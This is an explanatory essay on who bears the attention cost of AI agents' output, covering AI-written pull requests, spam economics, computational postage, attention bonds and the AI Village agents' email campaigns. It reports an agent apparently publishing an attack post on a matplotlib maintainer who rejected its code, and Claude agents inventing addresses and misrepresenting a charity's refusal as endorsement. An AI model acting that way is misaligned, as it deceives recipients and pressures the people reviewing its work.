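# Who pays for the attention that AI agents' output takes from other people

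## What an attention cost is and why the sender seldom pays it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending email or submitting code, with little or no human approval of each step. Agents can write bug reports, research papers and business proposals very cheaply, but recipients still have to decide whether to read them, whether to believe them and what to answer. The time this takes is an attention cost, and the sender (the person or organisation for whom the agent produces and sends the output) usually bears none of it. Economists studied this problem in email spam long before AI, and cheap AI output has since caused the same problem in software projects, journals and offices.

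In November 2025 a contributor to the programming language OCaml submitted a pull request, or proposed code change, of more than 13,000 lines to support debugging programs on macOS. "I did not write a single line of code", the contributor explained in a reply that Stein (2025) quotes; AI had written it over several days of supervision. Some of the new files named as their author a real programmer who had not submitted them. Asked why, the contributor answered, "Beats me. AI decided to do so and I didn't question it." In the forum thread *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, an OCaml developer pointed out that the change looked largely copied from OxCaml, a variant of the language, and that people were already preparing that work for OCaml itself. Gabriel Scherer, one of the maintainers who review changes and decide which to accept, then closed the request. According to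 BestHub's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*, his reasons included the lack of a design discussion, legal doubt over the author credits and the shortage of people able to review so large a change.

### Screening, refuting and replying

Several people spent time on that request, and the project got nothing from it. Their attention cost is the time and effort they spent, valued by what else they could have done with it. A recipient here is anyone who must deal with the output, whether or not they asked for it.

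The attention cost has three parts. Screening means deciding whether a message deserves a closer look. Refuting means discovering that a plausible claim is wrong and showing why, as the developer did by tracing the OCaml change to OxCaml. Replying means answering, explaining a rejection, or continuing the exchange that follows.

Screening is quick and unreliable. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026), a theoretical paper on inference with limited attention, contrasts scanning an abstract, which people can do for many papers but which will often lead them to misjudge the work, with reproducing an experiment, which is accurate but scarce. Code reviewers screen by rules of thumb. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with code-review experience and found that 66.5% want an AI-written pull request to pass its automated tests before they look at it, and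 64.9% put off or skip one with a vague, generic description. Visible effort used to be another clue. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, took the work of opening a pull request as evidence of commitment, which made it a costly signal (an act that conveys information because it is harder or more expensive for those who lack the quality it indicates).

Replying also takes attention, which is easy to overlook. Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the database query engine Apache DataFusion, complains in an earlier post, *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), of getting what look like unedited AI responses to review comments within minutes. Lamb learns little from such exchanges and doubts that the contributors learn much either. Refusing a contribution can take even more attention. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the charting library matplotlib,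 closed a pull request for a minor speed improvement from an account that an autonomous agent appeared to run. The agent responded with a blog post attacking Shambaugh, as Willison (2026) and Mossdorf, in *WTF*, recount.

Recipients can save time by not replying, but then a beginner who made an honest mistake gets no explanation either. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, collected 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop, meaning low-quality AI output passed on without care. In most cases the maintainers gave no reason for the label or the closure. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July, counting only the pull requests that maintainers labelled. One maintainer quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) had enjoyed correcting newcomers' errors because they came from a real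 effort to learn, but now felt that it was "free work for robots to validate their code".

### Simon on attention

The idea that messages use up something scarce goes back at least to the economist Herbert Simon. Conversable Economist's *economics of information overload thoughts from herb simon* (2015) reprints long passages of his 1971 essay *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*. Simon begins with neighbours who bought their daughter a pair of rabbits. As the rabbits breed, lettuce becomes scarce. Information likewise consumes its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and somebody has to decide how to divide that attention.

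The same essay makes a less often quoted point, that "most of the cost of information is the cost incurred by the recipient". Simon suggested that friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the hours they spent reading it. The total alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel. Organisations also leave out reading time, on a larger scale. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, quotes Simon's story of a foreign office whose teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The office replaced them with much faster printers. Apparently no one asked whether the officials who read the dispatches, including the minister, could take in the larger volume.

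Simon concluded from this that a new computer or department eases the load on everyone else only if it takes in more information than it gives out. An agent that reads two hundred messages and passes on three meets this condition, but one that writes two hundred does not, however good the messages are.

### Externalities and extractive contributions

Simon's newspaper readers chose their newspaper and could weigh its whole cost against what they got from it. The sender of an unrequested message decides to send it, but the recipient bears most of the cost. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the person who decides on it. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (2025), which proposes a tax on online platforms that capture attention, describes the externality as a gap between two costs. The private marginal cost is what the platform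 pays to capture one more unit of attention, and the social marginal cost is what that unit costs society. A platform that considers only its private cost will capture too much attention. For email spam, economists have estimated the externality ratio, which is the cost an activity imposes on others divided by what it earns for those who do it.

Open-source developers arrived at a similar idea from their own experience. In the book *Working in Public*, Nadia Eghbal calls a contribution extractive when the effort of reviewing and merging it outweighs the benefit to the project's producers. Willison (2025) reproduces the passage, which gives the example of a pull request "too complex or unwieldy to review, given the potential upside". The compiler project LLVM has built its policy on AI tools around that passage. The policy's golden rule is that the project should get more out of a contribution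 than its reviewers put in, and maintainers can label pull requests "extractive" if they are not making progress.

Eghbal also explains why this affects open source so badly. According to *Working in public*, Scattered Thoughts' summary of the book, a finished release is a public good, which any number of people can copy without leaving less for anyone else. A living project is a common-pool resource, because upkeep draws on someone's limited effort. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) compares contributors who use AI to the herders in Garrett Hardin's parable of the commons, who each gain the whole value of one more animal but bear only a fraction of the damage to the pasture.

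### Three break-even rates

How large the gap is depends on five quantities. Let *c* be what it costs to make a message, *s* what the sender gains if the recipient accepts it, *b* what the recipient's project gains in that case, *r* the cost of reviewing it, and *p* the share of such messages that the project accepts. On average, per message:

- the sender gains *ps* − *c*, which is positive when *p* > *c*/*s*;
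- the project gains *pb* − *r*, which is positive when *p* > *r*/*b*;
- the two together gain *p*(*s* + *b*) − *c* − *r*, which is positive when *p* > (*c* + *r*)/(*s* + *b*).

Each right-hand side is a break-even rate, the share of messages that must be useful to make sending them worthwhile. A selfish sender considers only the first rate.

Suppose a code change costs an agent's user $0.50 to make. If the project accepts it, the user gains $20 (from a line on a CV, say) and the project gains $100. Reviewing it takes 30 minutes of a maintainer's time, which is worth $60 an hour, so *r* is $30. The figures are invented, but the half hour is realistic. Robertson (2026), in *Who reviews the patch AI helped write?*, imagines a patch that takes five minutes to draft with AI and a reviewer who needs half an hour to decide what to test.

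| Share accepted | Sender, per message | Project, per message | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $0.00 | −$27.50 | −$27.50 |
| 10% | +$1.50 | −$20.00 | −$18.50 |
| 25.4% | +$4.58 | −$4.58 | $0.00 |
| 30% | +$5.50 | $0.00 | +$5.50 |
| 50% | +$9.50 | +$20.00 | +$29.50 |

The sender gains whenever the project accepts more than 2.5% of the changes. The sender and project combined gain only above 25.4%, and the project alone gains only above 30%, which is Eghbal's line between extractive and other contributions. Between 2.5% and 25.4%, the changes produce a combined loss, but the sender still gains by sending them. At 10%, a hundred requests earn the sender $150 and cost the project $2,000.

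Cheaper production makes this worse. If *c* falls from fifty cents to five, the sender's break-even rate drops to 0.25%, while the joint rate falls only slightly, to 25.0%. The labour of writing used to keep volume down, since nobody would spend an hour worth $60 for a one-in-ten chance of $20. Wiles (2026), in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, calls that effort "a natural gating mechanism".

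If the sender had to pay the $30, they would spend $30.50 for a gain of at most $20, so they would send nothing, not even a change certain to be accepted and worth $100 to the project. A charge that counts only the review time ignores the benefit to the project, which is also an externality.

Screening can greatly lower the joint break-even rate. Suppose the maintainer first spends two minutes, worth $2, checking each request, and this filters out four in five bad requests without losing any good ones. The rate falls from 25.4% to 8.9%. If the same two minutes catch only one bad request in five, it falls only to 23.2%. Screening therefore helps much more when bad work looks bad, and AI has made that less likely. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) adopts a definition of slop whose first feature is superficial competence, meaning that the work looks good but has little substance.

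The $100 may also be too high. In *That pure AI contribution is not contributing much*, Saucer (2026), another DataFusion developer, says of people who hand an open issue to an agent and post the result: "I could have dropped that issue into an agent just as easily." If so, the contribution saves the project only the fifty cents it would have spent running the agent itself, which doesn't justify a $30 review at any acceptance rate.

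### Congestion

So far we have assumed that a review costs $30 regardless of what else is waiting. In a busy queue it costs more, because each additional message also delays all the others. Economists call this effect congestion.

Suppose a maintainer can complete ten reviews a week. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and vary in difficulty, the average time from arrival to answer is 1/(10 − *a*) weeks when *a* requests arrive per week. That is half a week when eight requests arrive per week, one week at nine, and two weeks at nine and a half. At ten or more, the backlog grows without limit. At nine a week, each request adds about nine weeks of waiting in total to the others, but its sender notices only the one week that the request itself waits.

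*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) finds the same problem in a model of markets for creative work, where whoever deploys an agent for profit ignores what the extra output adds to everyone else's search costs. In that model the harm grows with the logarithm of the volume, so each further item does less damage than the one before, whereas in a queue close to its limit each further item does more. This is probably because a buyer can stop looking after finding a good picture, while a maintainer who feels bound to answer everybody has to keep going.

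*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle 2026) models a market for research papers in which the number an author writes is inversely proportional to the cost of writing, and authors get some benefit from a paper even if nobody reads it. Readers have a fixed amount of attention and can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it unchecked. They know each author's reputation, which is the probability that a paper by that author is correct. As papers multiply, the shadow price of attention rises. This is the value of what a reader gives up by spending attention on one paper instead of another. If a correct result is worth 1 to its user, a wrong one does damage of 2, and a check costs 0.3, readers ignore authors with reputations below 0.3, trust those at 0.85 or above, and check the ones between. If a check costs 0.6, they check only those between 0.6 and 0.7. As the cost of writing approaches zero, the range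 of reputations they check narrows to a single point at two thirds. Readers still check as many papers as before, but the share of all papers they check approaches zero.

The model is theoretical and has no data behind it, but it allows for the problem to ease. The outcome depends on the ratio between the effort of writing and the attention needed to check the result. If AI reduces the attention needed for checking proportionally faster than the effort of writing, the band widens and readers turn to unknown authors again.

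Recipients under this kind of pressure may also stop accepting outside work. Monperrus argues that human review of output produced at machine speed doesn't just slow the process but fails, because reviewers burn out and cut corners. The maintainers quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* give some support to this. One project had stopped assigning issues to outsiders, and another had blocked contributors for the first time in its ten years. Those measures also affect careful contributors, who then bear part of a burden that other senders created.

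### Why refuting usually costs more than asserting

In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini remarked that refuting bullshit takes "an order of magnitude" more energy than producing it, a remark now called Brandolini's law. The blog post *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019) says he had just been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* when a television debate between the journalist Marco Travaglio and Silvio Berlusconi came on. The remark is a quip and the factor of ten isn't a measurement, but there are good reasons to think that refuting bullshit does take more energy than producing it.

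Refuting a claim takes more work than making it plausible, because the refuter has to find the fault and then show it to others. If a report says that a program has a security hole somewhere but gives no input that triggers it, a refutation has to cover every input an attacker might try. The author can also choose a claim that is easy to make, while the recipient has to deal with the one that arrives.

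A maintainer can check the same report within a minute if it includes an input that makes the program crash. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei sorts tasks by how long they take to check compared with how long they take to do. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. An essay may take longer to fact-check than to write, and a new diet takes a sentence to propose and years to test. Wei also observes that work done in advance can make a task easier to check. Reading code for errors is tedious, but with a thorough set of test cases anyone can check a solution at once. LLVM applies this idea, giving as an example of a good contribution one that comes with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler's changes to a program preserve its meaning.

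Passing tests shows only that code does what the tests check, though. Rahman and colleagues asked the same reviewers how willing they were to accept changes that had passed all automated tests, without further explanation. For a change meant to tidy code without altering its behaviour, 52.3% were likely to accept it from a human author and 19.7% from an AI. The true gap may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned human explanation. Even for human authors, nearly half of the reviewers wanted more than passed tests.

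### Wrong output, and too much right output

The attention cost of AI output has two sources. People spend time finding out that some of the output is wrong, and there is more correct output than they can handle. Simon's foreign office had the second problem, since nobody suggested the dispatches were false.

In the worked example, wrong output lowers *p*, and the sender can raise *p* by checking the work before sending it. Checking does not raise *p* when the output is correct but there is too much of it. Saucer received three AI-written requests for the same problem in one day. If it had received four, all of them correct, the project could still have merged only one. That is an acceptance rate of 25%, just under the joint break-even rate.

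A full queue of good work also makes the recipient's time more valuable. If the queue always holds a change that is worth $100 and certain to be accepted, spending half an hour on anything else costs the project $100 instead of $30. A request with an even chance of success earned the project $20 on average in the table, but now it loses $50 on average.

Some work falls between the two sources because it works as described but nobody needs it. Lamb still sees much AI-written code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or one that no user has. Rahman and colleagues similarly distinguish correctness from reviewability, since a correct change may be hard to review if it lacks a rationale, arrives in one enormous piece, or comes from somebody who won't be there to maintain it. In their survey, 77.8% of respondents said the number of pull requests needing review had risen since AI-written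 ones became common.

As agents improve, the cost will probably shift from the first source to the second. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, describes the first half of that shift. About 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, now involve AI, and over the past year the fixes have gone from completely wrong to roughly right. De Icaza welcomes this because users who once sent complaints now send patches. SwiftTerm doesn't get the "massive daily flood" that has overwhelmed larger projects, and de Icaza can still read what comes in.

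## Email spam: what it costs and the attempts to charge senders

Spam, or unsolicited bulk email, has been a nuisance since the 1990s. Spammers send it to make money, so economists can compare what they earn with what everyone else loses. The main estimates date from 2004 to 2012 and describe email as it was then.

### The estimate of $20 billion a year

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. They estimated that spammers and the merchants who advertise through them took in about $200 million a year worldwide. Other people therefore lost about $100 for every dollar that spam brought in, an externality ratio of about 100 to 1.

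Most of the $20 billion is time that people spend deleting spam. Stop Junk Mail (2012), a British campaign blog, rebuilt that part of the sum from the paper's assumptions:

1. Spammers send 90 billion emails a day and 1.2% get past the filters, which puts 1.08 billion a day in people's inboxes.
2. Deleting one takes five seconds, so people spend 547.5 million hours a year on it.
3. At an average wage of $25 an hour, that time is worth $13.7 billion.

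Rao and Reiley added $6.5 billion for anti-spam software, the staff who run it and extra servers. *The economics of spam* (Hern, 2012) quotes them as writing that mail servers need more than five times the capacity they would need without spam. Their total was low for its time, as Ferris Research had estimated a worldwide cost of $130 billion for 2009.

The two economists also compared spam with other activities that harm bystanders. By the figures Hern reports, car theft costs society about $10 billion a year and earns thieves about $1 billion, a ratio of 10. Driving costs other people about five cents a mile and brings in about 60 cents, a ratio below 0.1. The theft ratio is uncertain, because Reiley and Rao's 2012 working paper of the same title puts spam's ratio at only three times that of car theft, which would make the theft ratio about 33. Spam does only about twice as much total damage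 as car theft, and its ratio is so high because it earns so little.

### How far to trust it

The economist Joshua Gans, who discussed the paper at a conference, calls the five seconds "a little rubbery". In Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?*, he describes a quick survey that suggested one second, which would cut the cost of users' time from $14 billion to $2.8 billion. Gans also doubts the $6.5 billion, which is about the annual revenue of the security company Symantec and leaves out what such companies gain from selling protection. He is partly right, because the companies' profits are a transfer, but their engineers' work is still a cost because they could have been building something else. Gans and Hern both give spammers' revenue as $300 million rather than $200 million. With that revenue and one second per email, the ratio falls to about 31 to 1.

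It is also unclear whose costs these are. The abstract assigns them to Americans, while the passage in Hern calls the same total "worldwide". Stop Junk Mail objects that the sum counts the whole world's spam as if Americans received all of it. The estimate is too high either way, because the sum includes too many emails for a cost to Americans, and $25 an hour is too much for most recipients worldwide. But the reconstructed sum also omits the time people lose when a filter hides a legitimate message, which Rao mentioned to Wood (2012) in *The surprising economics of spam* and which would raise the estimate.

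Stop Junk Mail's other complaint is weaker, because time has value outside paid work. Divided among 243.5 million American internet users, the time spent deleting spam comes to 22 seconds a day each, worth 15 cents, and the blog calls it absurd to suppose that people would otherwise have earned that money. But 22 seconds a day adds up to more than two hours a year.

The revenue figure excludes the benefit to people who buy from spam. Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) argue that there is real demand for receiving spam, and they treat non-deceptive commercial spam as a form of advertising. Still, buyers would have to gain many times the $200 million they spent before their benefit approached the cost of spam.

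Gans mainly disagrees about how to interpret the total cost. Rao and Reiley calculated that without filters, people would receive 100 times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion. Gans answers that this loss could never happen because people would give up email first. On that view, the $8 billion to $20 billion a year is the price of a system in which strangers can write to anyone, and people who find it too high can move to closed networks.

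### Breaking even on one sale in a million

Spammers can break even on very few sales because sending email costs them so little. According to Laurie and Clayton's *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, the going rate in 2004 was about $50 per million emails. A merchant who pays $20 to $50 per million emails and makes $50 on each sale breaks even at one sale per 1 to 2.5 million emails. Stop Junk Mail, summarising Rao and Reiley, gives a break-even response rate of 0.0001%, or one in a million, compared with roughly 2% for paper junk mail.

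Some campaigns did worse. Researchers infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent spam, and followed almost 350 million emails over 26 days. Schneier on Security's *The Economics of Spam* (2008) quotes their result of 28 sales worth $2,731.88, which is about $8 per million emails. Rao and Reiley's totals imply even less, about $6. Anyone who paid $20 per million would have lost money at those rates, so perhaps the botnets' operators did much of the selling themselves, or the quoted prices covered only emails that got through. Blacklists stopped three-quarters of the Storm emails, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam*, a summary of Rao and Reiley's paper by their journal's managing editor. The Storm researchers warned against applying their conversion rate to other campaigns.

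AI now generates over 51% of spam, according to *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025). The share is 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a colleague or supplier (Okeke, 2025). Both figures come from a study of unwanted email sent between February 2022 and April 2025, by researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks. The researchers used an automatic detector. To measure how often it wrongly flagged human writing, they assumed that people had written everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 (KBI.Media, *New Research Finds 51% Of Spam Emails Are Now Generated Through AI*).

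These are shares, so we can't tell from them whether recipients now lose more time than in 2012. The saving to spammers may also be small, because a spammer who sends the same text to millions of people pays almost nothing per email for writing it.

### Postage paid in computing time

Economists usually propose to correct an externality by charging whoever causes it. Email has no built-in way to collect money, and Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that senders pay in computing time instead. One of them had come back from a short holiday to 241 messages. Their scheme works as follows:

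1. The sender's computer takes the message, the time and the recipient's address, and boils them down to a single number, *x*.
2. It then computes *y* = *f*(*x*), where *f* is a "pricing function" that takes, say, ten seconds to work out.
3. It sends *y* along with the message and the time.
4. The recipient's mail program checks *y*, which takes about a hundredth of a second. If *y* is wrong or the time is not recent, the program discards the message before anyone sees it.

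Dwork and Naor's simplest pricing function is based on taking a square root modulo a prime number *p*. The sender must find a *y* whose square leaves the remainder *x* when divided by *p*. If *p* is 23 and *x* is 13, one answer is 6, because 36 is 23 plus 13. Finding an answer takes roughly as many multiplications as *p* has binary digits, while checking it takes only one. They suggest a prime with 1,024 binary digits.

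The time needed to compute a pricing function must grow in proportion to the number of emails, so a thousand emails take about a thousand times as long as one. That would also rule out welcome bulk mail, such as a conference announcement. Dwork and Naor therefore let a central authority hold a secret shortcut that makes the function easy to compute. The authority would stamp bulk mail for a fee, which it could pass on to the recipients. Each user would also keep a list of frequent correspondents who can send them mail without computing the function.

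Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently and published in 1997, needs no central authority. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the date and a number into a short text, then runs it through a hash function, which turns text into an unpredictable string of digits. It keeps changing the number until the result begins with a required number of zeros. Finding 20 binary zeros takes about a million attempts on average, but the recipient can check the result with one. Including the address and date prevents spammers from reusing the text for other people or on later days.

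### Why computing time was the wrong price

Laurie and Clayton asked how hard the puzzle would have to be. In the corrected September 2004 version of their paper, they estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists. They then calculated in two ways how many emails a spammer's computer could be allowed to send.

Laurie and Clayton used spammers' profits to calculate how long each puzzle would have to take. A spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to buy, power and connect, so a spammer with 100 computers who wanted a profit of $100 a day needed each one to bring in $2. Spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per email, and Laurie and Clayton thought advertisers could afford to pay that again. At a response rate of 0.003%, an advertiser would need to make $33.33 on each sale to cover that price, and sellers of fake medicine were charging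 $59.95 for goods that cost them $2.50. At 0.1 cents per email, a computer would bring in $2 by sending 2,000 emails a day. Each puzzle would have to take 43 seconds to limit the computer to that number.

Spammers would buy fast computers, so a limit of 2,000 emails would have to be set for the fastest machines. Even the fairest puzzles then available took four times as long on the slowest machines, so ordinary users with those machines could send only about 500 emails, roughly eight times the average of 60.

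The other calculation assumes that spammers steal their computing time. With a million hijacked computers, each would have to send 47,000 emails a day to keep up the spam volume of June 2004. To cut spam to 1% of legitimate email, the puzzle would have to take 346 seconds, almost six minutes, which would limit each computer to 250 emails a day. That is only about four times the average user's 60.

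Laurie and Clayton tested both limits on records from about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. On the day studied, 0.62% of them sent more than eight times the average and 1.56% sent more than four times. The problem was worse when measured by the hour, because spammers' computers run all day while many people switch theirs on shortly before sending. By that measure, the puzzles would have hindered 5% or 13% of legitimate users, depending on the limit. Laurie and Clayton concluded that honest senders would need an advantage of many orders of magnitude for the idea to work.

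The figures are long out of date, but the problem remains. A puzzle takes the same computation whether or not the recipient wants the message, and a spammer can solve puzzles on hijacked computers at their owners' expense. One later proposal was to give easier puzzles to senders with good reputations. That could work, but a mail provider that knows senders' reputations can already block the bad ones without puzzles.

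Puzzles meant for people had a similar problem. Email companies made anyone opening an account pass a CAPTCHA, a test such as reading distorted letters, so spammers hired workers to solve the tests. Conversable Economist reports that the advertised wage fell from nearly $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs solved in 2007 to $1 in 2009.

### Attention bonds

*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposed an attention bond, a charge that depends on what the recipient thinks of the message.

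1. The recipient announces how much money a stranger must put at risk.
2. The stranger deposits at least that much with a first message. If the deposit is missing or too small, the mail system destroys the message.
3. The recipient reads the message and then decides, without having to give a reason, whether to keep the money or release it.
4. The recipient can put welcome senders on a list, and they write for free from then on.

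Senders know what is in their messages before recipients do, so the bond makes senders decide which messages are worth sending. Suppose a recipient requires a $2 bond from every sender and keeps the bonds of nine in ten advertisers but only one in twenty old acquaintances. An advertiser then loses $1.80 on average, and an acquaintance loses 10 cents.

Loder and colleagues also show that bonds can beat a perfect filter, one that costs nothing and never makes a mistake. Here is an example with invented numbers. A hundred strangers each want to send an email. Each email takes the recipient two and a half minutes to deal with, which costs $2.50 at $60 an hour. The email is worth between nothing and $3 to the recipient and between nothing and $2.50 to its sender, with all values equally likely and no link between the two. Sending is free, and the recipient keeps every bond, as in the simplest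 version of the model.

| | Emails read | Recipient | Senders | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100 | −$100.00 | +$125.00 | +$25.00 |
| Perfect filter | 17 | +$4.17 | +$20.83 | +$25.00 |
| Bond of $1.75 | 30 | +$22.50 | +$11.25 | +$33.75 |
| Bond of $1.00 | 60 | $0.00 | +$45.00 | +$45.00 |

The filter lets through only emails worth more than $2.50 to the recipient, which is what reading one costs them. It blocks an email worth $1.50 to the recipient and $2.40 to the sender, even though reading it would leave them better off by $1.40 in total. If the sender posts a $1.75 bond and the recipient keeps it, the sender gains 65 cents and the recipient gains 75 cents.

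A bond doesn't always produce a larger combined gain than the filter. If the emails were worth at most $2 to their senders, the filter would produce a combined gain of $20.83 and the recipient's best bond only $18.75. An earlier version of the paper, *Information Asymmetry and Thwarting Spam* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2004), claims an advantage for recipients in "certain cases, though not all".

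### How recipients could abuse the bond

The last two rows of the table show one form of abuse, overcharging. In the model, the bond that earns the recipient most is half the difference between the most a sender can gain and what the recipient gains on average from reading. The most a sender can gain is $2.50 and the recipient loses $1 on average, so the difference is $3.50 and the bond is $1.75. The bond that is best for everyone together equals the recipient's average loss, $1. By charging the higher price, the recipient turns away thirty emails that would have produced a combined gain of $11.25.

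A recipient can also keep a welcome sender's money and then add that sender to the free list. Loder and colleagues give several reasons not to keep the money. Returning it shows real interest, a reputation for returning it attracts good senders, and senders with little time will write to people who charge less. Two people who write to each other regularly would waste effort by charging each other. These reasons all assume that the recipient wants more mail from welcome senders.

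Someone can pretend to be interested in a product just to attract its sellers and keep their bonds. Loder and colleagues suggest that seized bonds could go to a charity or the government, which would remove the reason to lie. But it would also remove the payment to the recipient, and in the example the recipient did better with the bond than with the filter because of that payment.

The practical objections are more serious. In *Attention Bonds* (2008), published in Internet and e-mail policy and practice, John Levine expects criminals to set up fake banks that confirm bonds and never pay them. A two-dollar bond would be a large part of a week's spending money for someone writing from an internet café in Ghana. Levine also estimates that if one email in a hundred carried a bond, the system would have to process about a thousand times as many payments as PayPal did at the time. Bonds would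 also need reliable proof of who sent each message, and Levine argues that with such proof there are more direct ways to deal with spam. Rao and Reiley add that criminals could hijack other people's accounts and use them to send thousands of paid messages to addresses the criminals own.

Evidence on how people respond to paid email is limited. Loder and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment by Kraut and colleagues in which senders who had to pay for email stamps wrote fewer messages and chose their recipients more carefully. The recipients did not take the postage as a sign that a message was valuable.

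### What email adopted instead

Email providers turned to filters, which look for words and links that appear in messages many users have marked as spam. Spammers responded by using odd spellings, changing their links and casting "not spam" votes themselves. In four months of Yahoo data from 2009, as Conversable Economist recounts, accounts that had never marked anything as spam cast 63% of the "not spam" votes. Providers also block computers and accounts that behave suspiciously. In 2011 Yahoo received about 2.5 million requests for new accounts a day, shut a quarter of them at once and shut another quarter within a week.

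Later standards let domain owners authenticate their mail. The owner of a domain such as example.com can now publish a list of the servers that may send its mail (SPF), add a cryptographic signature to each message (DKIM), and tell recipients' providers what to do with mail that fails these checks (DMARC). A spammer can pass all three with a newly registered domain, but the checks make it harder to exploit the good reputation of someone else's domain.

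Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends Gmail users about 5,000 or more emails a day to authenticate their mail. Their marketing emails must also let recipients unsubscribe with one click. Google tells these senders to keep the share of their emails that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Those who go over the limit risk having their mail blocked or sent to the spam folder.

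This works somewhat like a bond, because the sender risks losing future access to inboxes, depending on how recipients react. But nobody receives compensation, and an email that people delete without complaining brings the sender no penalty. If 5,000 people each spend five seconds on one, they lose about seven hours in total, and the sender stays under the upper limit if fewer than 15 complain.

The providers pay for most of this system and recover the money from advertisers and subscribers. Honest senders bear some of the burden too, because they have to set up authentication and they lose mail that is mistakenly filtered as spam. Filtering costs a large provider less per user, and Reiley and Rao think this helped concentrate email in a few companies. Gans suspects that those companies, like the security firms, have little reason to want spam to end.

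Rao and Reiley preferred to target spammers' income, for instance through the few banks that processed their payments. They also discuss a colleague's idea of placing fake orders with the merchants. Gans once proposed a similar plan to Yahoo and Google and learned that it would count as an attack under American law. Raids on botnets did reduce spam. It fell by a third worldwide in March 2011, when Microsoft and its partners seized the computers that controlled Rustock, a botnet that could send 30 billion emails a day.

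### Emails written one at a time

Filters and complaint limits work best against a sender who says the same thing to many people. An AI agent can write each email from scratch for its recipient, which leaves no repeated wording for filters to detect, though they can still check the sender's domain and links. The agent's user can also spread the mail over several domains to keep each one below 5,000 emails a day.

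Such an email costs more to produce than spam, so it needs a higher response rate to break even. If it costs one cent and a sale earns $50, the sender breaks even at one sale in 5,000 emails, about 200 times the rate that spam needs at $50 per million emails. If every email arrives and takes 30 seconds to judge, recipients spend a total of 42 hours for each sale. For ordinary spam at its break-even rate, they spend 17 hours, using Rao and Reiley's figures of 1.2% of spam arriving and five seconds to judge each one. Computational postage would hardly matter to this sender, since a 43-second puzzle on Laurie and Clayton's dollar-a-day computer costs a twentieth of a cent.

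A bond of a dollar or two would matter a great deal, and agents are getting better at paying. With x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released in 2025, a web server can respond to a program's request with a price, and the program pays and resends the request. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same year, keeps a signed record of what a user has allowed an agent to buy. Both are meant for purchases, not email postage. A mail server could probably use something like x402 to collect deposits from strangers, which would deal with part of Levine's objection about payment systems. It would not help the sender in Ghana, and an agent with money to spend would be an easy target for people who pretend to be interested so they can keep the deposits.

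## AI agents that email strangers

Since April 2025 a small non-profit called Sage has run the AI Village, an experiment in which AI models from several companies work together. Each agent has its own computer and email account, and they share a group chat. Sage sets them a goal, usually for a week or two, and anyone can follow what they do. In the autumn of 2025 the agents began emailing strangers in large numbers. Sage earned nothing from these emails, so the case shows that agents' messages can take up people's attention even when nobody is trying to profit.

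### Three hundred emails to charities and journalists

In October, the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty, so they built a web page for checking which benefits a person can claim and offered it to charities. In November, they had to make a daily puzzle game popular, so they wrote to game journalists and podcast hosts. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that the four agents running on Anthropic's Claude models tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or made-up claims. Only a few dozen reached anybody, because the agents had also made up most of the addresses.

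Heifer International was the only charity that answered, and it turned the agents down in two separate replies. One agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, told the others that the refusal was "social proof" because Heifer had "validated" the tool while declining it. Later emails described Heifer first as finding the tool valuable and then as having adopted it. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Christine Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, quotes a claim that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check over 100 million potential beneficiaries. Another agent, Claude Opus 4.1, repeated the story even though it had correctly noted the refusal in its own memory file.

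A charity worker could delete such an email in seconds, but anyone who took it seriously would have had to ask Heifer whether it was true. Answering would have taken Heifer's time too, even though it never received the emails. Made-up addresses luckily prevented most of this, but by December the agents were writing to real ones.

### Thank-you notes on Christmas Day

On 22 December Adam Binksmith, Sage's director, asked the ten agents to do as many "random acts of kindness" as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. Binksmith may have meant this rule to prevent useless acts, but it also gave the agents a reason to seek replies.

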